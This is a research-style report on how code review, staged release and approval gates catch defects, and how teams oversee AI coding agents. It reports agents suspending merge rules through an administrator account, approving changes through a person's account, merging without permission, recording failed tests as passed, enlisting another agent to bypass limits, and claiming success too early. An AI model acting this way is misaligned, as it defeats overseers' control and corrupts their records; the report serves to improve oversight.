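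This assumes that reviewers miss the same share of whatever reaches them, but they may miss more of the rarer and harder faults that get past a machine. Boehm and Basili report that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defects, so combining them would catch more. But they ask whether a team that invests in all three is paying to remove the same defects three times, and say that much of the available data can't be used to answer this.

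Jones also sorts defects by where they began. Coding mistakes are the largest group, at 35% of all defects, but teams remove 95% of them before delivery. They remove only 77% of mistakes in the requirements, which state what the program should do, and 85% of mistakes in the design. As a result, requirements and design account for 56% of the defects that reach customers, and code for 12%. This makes sense because tests check a program against its requirements, so a program that correctly implements a mistaken requirement will pass. For an AI agent, plan approval is often a person's first chance to see that the agent has misunderstood the request.

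These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Jones says the averages come from more than 13,000 projects but doesn't show the underlying data, and he counts customers' reports only for the first 90 days after delivery. The figures also treat all defects alike. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. In a program with 5,000 defects, that would be 15. The severity of the defects that get past the last check could therefore matter far more than whether there are 175 or 446 of them.

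### Does a late fix cost a hundred times more?

If the order of checks doesn't change how many defects escape, the case for checking early must depend on cost. Programmers have long been taught that a mistake becomes much more expensive to fix with each stage it goes unnoticed, up to a hundred times more after delivery. The usual source for this claim is a chart in Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*.

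In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the claim and found that nearly every citation led back to that book or to Boehm's related work. The chart combines figures from large 1970s projects at IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and TRW, an engineering company. Nobody published the individual data points, and for two of the four sources it isn't clear whether "cost" meant hours or money. The IBM source is Fagan's paper, in which he says that early rework is 10 to 100 times cheaper but gives no measurements to support the ratio.

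Other versions have even less evidence behind them. A popular textbook gives the cost of fixing a design error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Many writers credit these figures to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigates folklore about software, traced the reference in *Rubric* to notes for a 1981 training course. The institute was part of IBM's internal training programme, and Bossavit could find no research it had done. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), he also found that one study cited for Boehm's curve had a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

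Boehm had already softened the claim in his 2001 list with Basili. They wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, but that the ratio is nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good design can reduce the ratio even in large systems by confining most fixes to small parts of the program.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, websites and medical devices. The typical team had about six people and worked for two months. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time to the minute and note where each defect began and where they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it found, so the results include the time spent looking as well as the repair. These are the median times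 per defect, in minutes:

| Where the mistake began | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

(Integration tests check that the parts work together, system tests try the whole program under realistic conditions, and acceptance tests involve its users.)

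A coding mistake took six minutes, or 60%, longer to fix at acceptance testing than at the first review. The rise was similar among the slowest tenth of fixes, which took at least 35 minutes at the first review and at least 60 at acceptance testing. All but one of the differences were too small or too uncertain to pass the researchers' statistical tests. The exception was mistakes made during project planning, which took three times as long to fix at unit testing as at the first review. Boehm's charts, by contrast, show rises of 40 to 100 times before the software reaches customers.

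The result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. Requirements mistakes took about twice as long to fix in the later tests, but the times varied so widely that the researchers couldn't tell this from chance. The teams they studied were also unusually disciplined, most of the projects were small, and the researchers didn't account for how serious each defect was. People at Toshiba and IBM have reported ratios above 100 between fixes after delivery and early fixes on large projects, though they too gave no raw data. At a NASA centre, however, some noncritical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Wilson (2021), who had taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years, concluded from the 171 projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that "it ain't so". Menzies and colleagues are more careful and say only that nobody should assume the effect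 always holds.

Their data also stop at delivery, which is the limit that matters most for our question. The claim about late fixes combines the work of correcting the code with the damage the fault does in the meantime. Correcting the shop's billing bug might take ten minutes in week one or week five, but by week five the shop owes four more weeks of refunds and some of the customers will have left. An agent that can repair its own code quickly reduces the work further but doesn't reduce that damage.

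Saving repair time is therefore a poor reason to add a checkpoint. If finding a coding mistake at review instead of acceptance testing saves six minutes, or $10, a half-hour review would have to find five such mistakes to pay for itself. The better reason is to stop faults from reaching customers or data. A check just before release does that as well as one three weeks earlier, except where early work is expensive to throw away.

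### What reviewers find

Most of what code reviewers write is about problems other than the faults that removal rates count. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sat in on nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and collected the results of 23 student reviews. They counted anything that the reviewers agreed was a problem, 759 findings in all. About 75% were problems such as unclear names, missing comments and badly organised code, which don't affect what the program does but make it harder to change later.

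*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same proportion when it classified more than 1,400 changes that people had made during review. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's study at Microsoft, found that developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but that reviews dealt with defects less than they expected. According to a summary of the study, *the unexpected outcomes of code review* (2013), the main obstacle was understanding the code. It is hard to find a bug in somebody else's code without knowing what the code is for and what depends on it.

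*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintenance. The title goes further than this evidence, because the share of comments about defects doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers caught. If a reviewer writes 20 comments and 3 of them identify defects, the code may have contained 3 defects or 30. At the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, about a fifth of the findings were faults in what the program did, but that was still eight or nine per review. The developers had already tried out their code before review, so a quick test had missed these faults.

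The blog Entropic Thoughts makes a similar case for review with a figure from the book *Making Software*. In the first hour of reviewing each day, a reviewer finds roughly one defect every ten minutes, as long as they read less than about 50 lines in that time. At $100 an hour, each defect costs about $17 to find. Reviewing the billing fix at this pace would take eight minutes.

Czerwonka and colleagues also measured when reviewers are most useful. When people reviewed a part of the program they had never seen, the programmers who wrote the changes judged 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, this had risen to 67%. Comments also became less useful as reviews grew, noticeably so at about 20 changed files. A team whose agents produce sprawling pull requests could therefore get more useful comments, with little extra reviewing time, by making the agents split them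 up and sending each piece to someone who already knows that part of the program.

Developers spend about six hours a week reviewing code, according to Czerwonka and colleagues, and a change typically waits about 24 hours for all its approvals. Much of this time goes to problems a machine could handle. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, sorted the problems that reviewers had raised into detailed types. *What are code reviews really good for?*, which appears to summarize the same study, reports that tools could have accurately detected 38% of the defects. Today's models can surely detect more, so people could leave names and layout to a machine and focus on what the change will do to customers.

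Comments on maintenance are useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments in which adding features or fixing errors took about 30% longer in a badly structured program than in a well-structured one that did the same thing. But easier maintenance is a side benefit for a team trying to prevent harm this month, and a reviewer can spend an hour on these comments without asking about refunds.

It is harder to establish whether review leads to fewer faults in the finished product. Bavota and Russo (2015), in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, cite earlier research in which parts of a program with a high share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. In their own study of three large open-source systems, unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs as reviewed ones. These comparisons are consistent with the removal rates, but changes were not randomly assigned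 to review. A change that skips review may be an emergency fix, which would be riskier anyway.

### Before or after the merge

Some teams let trusted developers merge changes first and have someone review them afterwards. The volunteers who develop the Apache web server have used both this order, called commit-then-review, and the reverse, called review-then-commit. In *Open Source Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby, German and Storey (2008) studied Apache's emails and code history. They attribute the project's success with both orders to frequent reviews of small, complete changes by a few people who know the code. Apache gave the freedom to merge first mainly to developers who had earned it, so its practice doesn't show that the order is unimportant for everyone.

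In *Comparing Pre-Commit Reviews and Post-Commit Reviews Using Process Simulation*, Baum and colleagues (2017) used a computer simulation of a development team to compare reviewing code before and after it is committed. The difference was often too small to matter in practice, and where it did matter, the better choice depended on the team's circumstances. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and the simulation modeled human developers.

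To prevent harm, a review has to come before the release. If a team releases a new version every Friday, a review the day after a merge usually still happens before any customer encounters the fault, so the whole loss can be avoided. If each merge goes live within minutes, the same review comes after the release. With Microsoft's typical wait of 24 hours, a billing fault would have affected customers for a day. To avoid delays, a team could let an agent merge changes to a help page's layout and review them later, but hold any change that affects payments until someone has reviewed it.

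Reviewing code after an agent merges it also risks letting other people and agents build on faulty code before anyone reads it. An agent can add a lot of code in a day, and the reviewer then has to work out how much of it depends on the mistake.

### Changes to running systems

Faults in code start to affect the business when the code is released. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) estimates that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. This makes changes an obvious place to look for faults, but the estimate doesn't show what share of changes cause an outage, or whether a person reviewing the change beforehand would have noticed the problem.

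Many companies respond by requiring approval from a board or a senior manager outside the team. DORA, a research group that is now part of Google, examined this practice in its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, based on a survey of people who work in software. Organisations that required this formal approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. Some of that link is true by definition, because DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often a team releases, and waiting for approval slows releases. More tellingly, DORA found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

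A survey can't show that the boards were useless, because a company may have set up its board after its changes kept failing, and they might have failed more often without one. But the result fits what Czerwonka and colleagues found about reviewers who don't know the code. A board member reading a summary of forty changes is in much the same position as a person answering permission prompts. DORA instead recommends review by colleagues during development, with automated tests to catch problems early.

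Staged release can help even when nobody recognises the fault in advance. The canary releases that Google recommends give a new version to a small share of users first. How much this helps depends on how the team finds out about the fault. Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders an hour, and a new version charges 2% of customers twice. Somebody notices after 20 double charges, and going back to the old version takes another hour.

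| | Everyone at once | 5% of customers first |
|---|---|---|
| Double charges per hour | 20 | 1 |
| Time until someone notices | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Double charges before the rollback | 40 | 21 |

The small stage prevents nearly all of the harm during the hour the shop takes to respond. It prevents none of the first 20 double charges, because the shop needs that many to notice the problem, however slowly they arrive. If the shop gives the new version to everyone after two hours, as many teams would, it will have seen only two double charges and will lose nearly all of the benefit. But a monitoring program can detect a crash within minutes, and then the small stage protects almost everybody.

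Catching a silent defect therefore takes either a long first stage or a better alarm. For the shop, an automatic check that no order has two charges would find the first double charge immediately, at either stage. A person could write that check in perhaps ten minutes, and it would cover every order, which a reviewer does not.

Rollback restores the program and limits how long a fault lasts, but it doesn't return money customers have lost or recover anything the release destroyed. A team can still make an irreversible change in stages, trying it first on a copy of the database, then on a hundred rows, and then on the rest. If the change is wrong, the hundred rows may be lost, but the other rows are safe.

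### More changes, and actions that nobody merges

Successive checks should combine in the same way for agents' code as for people's, though the share of defects each check removes may differ. If agents tripled the amount of code a team produces, with the same density of faults, the number of defects reaching customers in Jones's example with an informal review would rise from 446 to about 1,340. To bring it back down, the team would need one more check that removes about 72% of the defects that reach it. That is well above Jones's average for informal review, and the reviewers would already have three times as much code to read. It is below the average for static analysis, so a machine check is more promising, provided that it finds faults the existing tests miss.

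DORA's later surveys offer early, indirect evidence on whether more output brings more failures. In the 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI use was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in release stability. DORA suggested that AI was leading teams to make larger changes, which are riskier. By the 2025 report, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery, but still with less stability. The surveys cover all kinds of AI assistance, including simple code suggestions, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Even so, they provide no evidence that existing checkpoints automatically keep up with the extra code.

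Menzies and colleagues' result may carry over too, since an agent can reread the code instead of remembering it, which should keep late repairs easy. A greater concern is that people may lose familiarity with the code if agents write most of the changes. Developers who write a change know that part of the program better afterwards and become better reviewers of the next one. At Microsoft, such experience doubled the usefulness of reviewers' comments.

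These records are least helpful for actions outside the code. Fagan's teams inspected designs and listings, Jones counted defects in delivered software, and Czerwonka and colleagues studied comments on code changes. None of this data would include a command that an agent runs on a live database, and such a command skips most of the stages whose effects multiply. A deletion in a migration can go through a test on a copy of the database, a merge review, a release gate and a trial on a hundred rows, and each stage can catch some of what the others miss. If the agent runs the same deletion directly on the live database, the only human check left may be a permission prompt.

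## Merge records from teams whose agents write the code

The records of companies that use coding agents cover agents' code on its way to real customers, which Fagan's and Jones's figures do not. GitHub stores which account approved each pull request, which version it approved and when, but it can't determine whether a person or an agent was using the account.

### 71 approvals at a startup

Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, ran into this problem in September 2026. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Manji, the company's technical lead, examined all 786 pull requests the company merged in its first twelve weeks of development, at least 657 of which (84%) probably involved agents. Manji was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outsiders check how a company protects its clients' data. To show that it controlled changes to its code, the company chose to require a second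 person to approve each one.

From 3 October, GitHub enforced the rule without exceptions. A pull request could be merged into the main code only if the tests had passed and an account other than the author's had approved it. Excluding routine bot updates, all 263 merges over the next two weeks met the rule. But in 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account, so GitHub's records show one colleague approving another's work. In 57 of the 71, the code also carried an agent's mark.

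Manji had set this up deliberately. Many Claude Code sessions ran at once under Manji's GitHub account, and one of them reviewed colleagues' pull requests, checked the test results and submitted approvals. Manji made some of the approval decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now say how many of the 71 changes a person had approved.

The other 192 merges were approved from two engineers' accounts. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer said they then check the agents' findings and decide, after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". This is a real human check, but the engineer may well miss a fault that the review agents missed.

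### Recomputing the gate

Manji also checked whether the rule had worked, instead of assuming GitHub had enforced it. For every merge, a script checked whether, before the merge, another account had approved the exact final version and that version had passed a test. The version matters because about a quarter of the pull requests merged after 27 September had changed after someone approved them.

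| Period | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| To 27 September, when administrators could usually skip approval | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October, with the rule in force but sometimes suspended | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, with the rule always in force | 273 | 267 |

In the middle period, agents used Manji's administrator rights to suspend the rule for individual merges, mostly during an urgent security repair. A script also recorded failed tests as passed. The six exceptions in the last period were merges between working branches, which the rule didn't cover, and the combined change met both conditions before it joined the main code.

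People make all of these mistakes too, but an agent with an administrator's account can both approve a change and turn off the rule that requires approval. Written instructions didn't prevent this kind of overreach. An agent that Manji had told only to do research merged two pull requests. Only three of the 45 standing corrections Manji gave the agents had a full technical safeguard behind them.

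The script needs only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so other teams could run it regularly. It would find suspended rules and outdated approvals, but not the problem with the 71 merges, all of which passed.

### Approvals with a condition

On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that somebody first fixed a fault that could let a wrong figure pass as valid. The condition was only in the text of the approvals, which the merge rule doesn't check, so GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals. Both changes were merged through Manji's account without the fix. Manji recommends that reviewers put conditions in a formal request for changes, which doesn't count as an approval.

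The same engineer found a test that had passed in the automated run but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's computer. Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested the code with something outside the pull request, such as real data or extreme values, and added little when they only read the changes. Similarly, most failures in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment came from people who never tested for a specific risk.

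To make approvals mean more, Manji proposes giving agents their own GitHub accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people. Agents could still comment, open pull requests and merge approved ones, but only people could change the rules. People would have to record their decisions through a channel that agents can't use. Bashi AI hadn't tested these changes, and three days after the study period its agents were still using Manji's account. Other teams may need to check their settings, because since September 2026 GitHub's own review agent has been able to give approvals that count towards the required number.

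The study covers one startup with three engineers, where the rule had been fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and used Claude to help analyse the data. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere, but any company whose agents use people's accounts could have the same gap in its records.

### Who reviews agents' work in public repositories

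The larger studies use public repositories. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 pull requests from five coding tools and recorded who made the first commit and who merged the result. Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests with Copilot, Cursor and Devin, while people started at least 95% with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools.

People carried out nearly all the merges, whoever had started the work. Automated accounts carried out only 54, or 0.24% of the total. In 33 of those, a person had reviewed the change first. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person could have told GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan point out that the logs show who carried out a merge but don't show who decided on it.

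The Bashi AI case is a reason to doubt even the first part. Chung and Hassan separated people from agents by account type and name, so their method would count merges as human when Bashi AI's agents made them through Manji's account. Their result shows that few agents merged under their own names in 2025.

A person can also merge a change without reviewing it. Pull requests from OpenAI's tools made up most of the sample, and about three quarters of them were settled without a recorded review, compared with fewer than one in ten from Copilot.

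*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews in the same dataset. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and 15.9% had some human participation.

In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same for agents' pull requests (30.1%) as for people's (30.8%). Much of the low overall figure may therefore reflect which projects use agents, rather than neglect of agents' work.

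About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as requests to fix something, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code. Reviewing that code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

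A maintainer can read a pull request carefully and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish these pull requests from neglected ones.

Public repositories are a poor guide to company practice. The projects were sampled because somebody had used an agent there, and a public project seldom has an auditor who wants to see a second approval. When a company requires approval, nearly every merge will have one on record, whether or not anybody read the code. The data are also old. More than 90% of Chung and Hassan's pull requests date from April to September 2025. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that by July 2026 an agent was landing 65% of the team's product pull requests.

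### Vercel lets low-risk changes through

Some companies have stopped requiring a person to approve every merge. Vercel, which hosts websites, used to require human approval for all 400 or more weekly pull requests in one of its largest repositories. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, people had approved over half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. This suggests that much of the required reviewing added little, though it doesn't prove that the reviews were careless, since a quick approval may be enough for a change of colour.

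Vercel now has a language model sort each pull request by risk. Changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk and need a person's approval. Changes to page design, documentation or tests are usually low-risk, and an agent can approve them. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high-risk, and certain parts of the code always need a human reviewer. Vercel first ran the sorting for about three weeks without showing engineers the labels, while it corrected the model's mistakes. It then showed them the labels, and only after that let the agent approve changes.

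The agent now reviews and merges 58% of pull requests in that repository. Vercel reports these changes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to merge | 29 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Pull requests per reviewer per week | 13 | just over 5 |
| Wait for a first review of large high-risk changes | 24.7 hours | 9.0 hours |
| High-risk changes that people rubber-stamped | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| High-risk changes where a review raised a security concern | 6.3% | 27.2% |
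| Releases rolled back per week | 2.8 | 1.9 |

Reviewers had less than half as many pull requests to read, but they rubber-stamped about the same share of the risky ones. However, they raised security concerns about four times as often. The extra time may have helped, and so may the warning that Vercel's agent posts on each high-risk change. In the experiments by Braz and colleagues, simply telling reviewers to look for security issues had a similar effect.

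Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that a person reviewed anyway. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. If both groups were equally safe, both reverted changes would be in the reviewed group by chance about one time in five. Engineers also chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed, and may have chosen the ones that worried them. With no reverts in 671 changes, the true revert rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or more than one a week at Vercel's volume.

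The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The model had correctly labelled the change high-risk, but the person who reviewed it missed the fault and approved it.

### Intercom, Honeycomb and Anthropic

At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, an agent approves 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. The agent does not approve large changes, which encourages engineers to split them up. According to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, the company reverted none of the hundred or so changes in its pilot. Downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. New code typically goes live 12 minutes after a merge, so a person has almost no time to catch a fault in between.

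Intercom also reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its servers' code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Agents had a part in over 93% of its pull requests but were the sole approvers of 19%, so people must have approved most of the AI-written code, and the gap doesn't show that agents are better reviewers. The few changes that people still write may also be the hardest. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* raises the related problem that, as agents approve more of the easy changes, the ones left for people become riskier, so people's revert rate rises even if they review just as well as before.

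Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, still has a person approve every pull request. Its merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. Incidents rose too, from an average of 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Compared with 2024, the company was merging about 2.5 times as many pull requests, so incidents per merge were about a third lower in the first quarter and about a sixth higher in the second.

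Human approval at every merge therefore didn't stop incidents from increasing with the number of changes. Without it, there might have been more incidents, and Honeycomb reports no spectacular failures caused by AI. But it credits this to several safeguards besides review, such as limiting what each part of the system can access and being able to switch off new features. Honeycomb is open to automatic approval, but first wants better written rules for a review agent to apply, faster tests and closer monitoring of live systems.

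Anthropic has the highest merge volume. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Five minutes of human review for each would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 people working full-time.

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers still own final approval, but that the company reserves human review for regulated or critical code. Some whole codebases require strict human approval. Agents review the rest, and people check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward the risky ones. "Final approval" therefore seems to mean that a person is responsible for the result, without necessarily reading every change.

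The Claude Code team sorts its changes more finely. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a model that decides whether each pull request needs zero, one or two human approvals, though some parts of the code always need a person. Anthropic employees then try a new version before customers get it, and the team releases it in stages. Between June and September, the number of merges more than doubled while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. More bad changes may still have got through, because the number of reverted changes would have risen by 20% if merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%.

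Anthropic has also moved its automated tests, which now run after merge and before deployment, according to Manji, who cites the post on source control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs grew 25-fold in six months. Testing after merge can still protect customers if a failed test blocks the release. But reviewers who approve a change before merge no longer have those test results to go on, so for these changes the release gate becomes more important than merge review.

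### What reverts leave out

All of these companies have an interest in the result. Vercel and Intercom are defending a decision they have already made, Anthropic sells the agent that writes and reviews its code, and Honeycomb sells tools for finding faults after release. Honeycomb is the most open about its problems and warns readers to distrust its own numbers too.

Most of the comparisons are also before-and-after, and much else was changing at the same time. Between June and September, Anthropic released several new models, and better models may write better code regardless of who reviews it. Honeycomb hired engineers and moved people to new projects. Intercom was reorganising its work to double its output, so the drop in downtime could have come from smaller changes or better tests.

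Reverts are also a poor measure of harm. Like Fagan's error counts, they include only faults that somebody noticed, and a team may fix a fault with another change instead of a revert. An incident count usually includes faults fixed that way, but it can also miss silent defects. None of these measures would include an agent leaking a payment key while it worked.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can fall even when nothing has improved. If agents start splitting each task into three pull requests, and the same number of tasks each lead to one revert, the share falls by two thirds.

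A better test would send low-risk changes at random either to a human reviewer or straight to merge, then look for faults over several months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faulty changes from 0.4% to 0.8%, the test would need about 5,800 changes in each group. That is more than half a year of work in Vercel's repository, but less than a day's merges at Anthropic.

### A person at every merge, or only at risky ones

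The simplest argument for having a person approve every merge is that nobody has to sort the changes correctly first. Vercel's model labels 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could merge without human approval unless a fixed rule catches them. An attacker could also hide instructions in a pull request to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk, although Vercel describes the worst outcome of an attack as one low-risk change being automatically approved. The company reduces this danger by never automatically approving changes from authors it doesn't trust.

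Clinton gives the best example of a person preventing harm at this stage. Anthropic had an agent that could investigate incidents but couldn't release a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another agent that could write code to push the fix for it. A human review gate stopped the change. The problem was that the first agent was getting around its limits, so an automatic reviewer might have approved the change if the code was good. This is a single case, and Clinton doesn't say how often the gate misses such workarounds.

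The case for sorting changes is that mandatory approval often becomes a formality when there are too many to read. At Vercel, many approvals came without a comment. At Bashi AI, an agent approved more than a quarter of merges. Honeycomb kept a person involved in every merge, and its incidents still rose with its output.

Sorting also makes sense on cost. Vercel reverted 2 of 1,184 low-risk changes, or 0.17%. If a review takes five minutes at $100 an hour and catches half of the faulty changes, it pays for itself only when the average faulty change does nearly $10,000 of damage. If there are ten times as many faulty changes as reverts, the figure falls to about $1,000. Most mistakes in a help page would still cost less than that, but a mistake in code that charges customers could easily cost more.

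On balance, the evidence favours sorting changes by risk for teams that produce more changes than people can read. The evidence is much stronger for page designs and documentation than for code whose faults stay hidden, because reverts are a poor measure of silent defects. Fixed rules should send payments, logins and database changes to a person whatever the model decides, and people should review a random sample of the changes labelled low-risk to check the labels. At the online shop, Vercel's rules would send the billing fix to a reviewer because it changes how customers pay. The approval should then come from an account that no agent can use.

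## How developers supervise agents in practice

By the time an agent opens a pull request, its user may have approved a plan, answered fifty prompts and interrupted it twice. Merge records contain none of this, but the companies that make agents log much of it, some developers publish their sessions, and researchers have asked other developers how they work.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, according to Anthropic.

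Users reject 3% of prompts, but most prompts are about harmless actions, so this rate doesn't show what share of harmful actions users catch. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.1% of prompts, while someone who rejected 3% at random would catch about 3% of the harmful ones. At a 3% rejection rate, users would be certain to miss some harmful actions only if more than 3% of prompts were harmful. If 10% were, users could catch at most 30% of the harmful ones.

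The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, either. A user may reject a safe plan because it is too elaborate, or because reading it made them realise they wanted something else. Rejecting a plan is also easy, since the agent hasn't built anything yet.

Still, the contrast suggests that many people read plans and have opinions about them. Objections to plans are also common, so the problem of rare targets should be milder. If a prompt takes ten seconds to answer and a plan takes two minutes to read, people spend between five and six minutes answering prompts for each one they reject, and about five minutes reading plans for each one they reject. The time per rejection is similar, but rejecting a plan can change the whole task, while rejecting a prompt usually changes one step. Plan approval therefore looks like a good use of attention, although these records don't show how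 many harmful plans people approve.

### Standing permissions

The 97% excludes actions that no longer trigger a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or run other commands. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so either about a quarter or about half of users had given the agent almost unlimited permission.

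25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands when they saw a prompt. If people catch the same share but see no prompts in a quarter of sessions, they catch about 10% overall, assuming dangerous commands are equally common in both kinds of session.

Writing more careful rules may not solve the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. When people could set rules, they mostly chose "ask", so they still had to decide at a prompt, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreach.

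Auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run any code. Most of the usage records here date from before Anthropic made auto mode the default, so they describe people who either approved actions themselves or turned off the approval prompts.

### Watching and interrupting

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people use full automatic approval more often as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

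More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the agent's work from when it starts on a message until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching for trouble.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users watch more closely, because they also run more fully automatic sessions. Someone who answers every prompt can stop the agent by refusing one, and seldom needs to interrupt. If people interrupted only in fully automatic sessions, and always at the same rate, doubling the share of those sessions from 20% to 40% would double interruptions from 5% to 10% of turns, slightly more than the rise Anthropic found. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from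 the start.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users made about 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. They made another 7% because they had enough help to continue alone.

Watching an agent work covers more than merge review, because the person can see commands as well as code. It also doesn't hold up the agent. But the person usually sees a command only after it has started running. At the online shop, deleting the duplicate charges might take less than a second. Someone watching could stop the agent from building on that mistake, but could not prevent the deletion. Watching is therefore better for catching a wrong approach than for stopping a single destructive command.

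People correct agents after a turn much more often than during one. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and pushed back after about 46% by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so these corrections often came soon enough to fix code on a branch, but too late to stop a leak that happened during the turn.

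### What people correct

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, over a quarter of them from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Using a language model, they identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and misreported its own work in 23%, typically by claiming success too early. Some episodes fell into more than one group.

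About 90.5% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. In some of these, an agent finalised a release without confirmation or deleted work that nobody had saved to the repository. The developers noticed these too late to prevent them.

The log showed how the problem was resolved in only 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed it after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. The 3% figure may understate how often agents notice their own mistakes, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer objected. A mistake that the agent repaired before anyone complained would normally be missing from the data. The 0.07% figure for serious damage may also be too low, since a leaked payment key that nobody noticed would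 be missing too.

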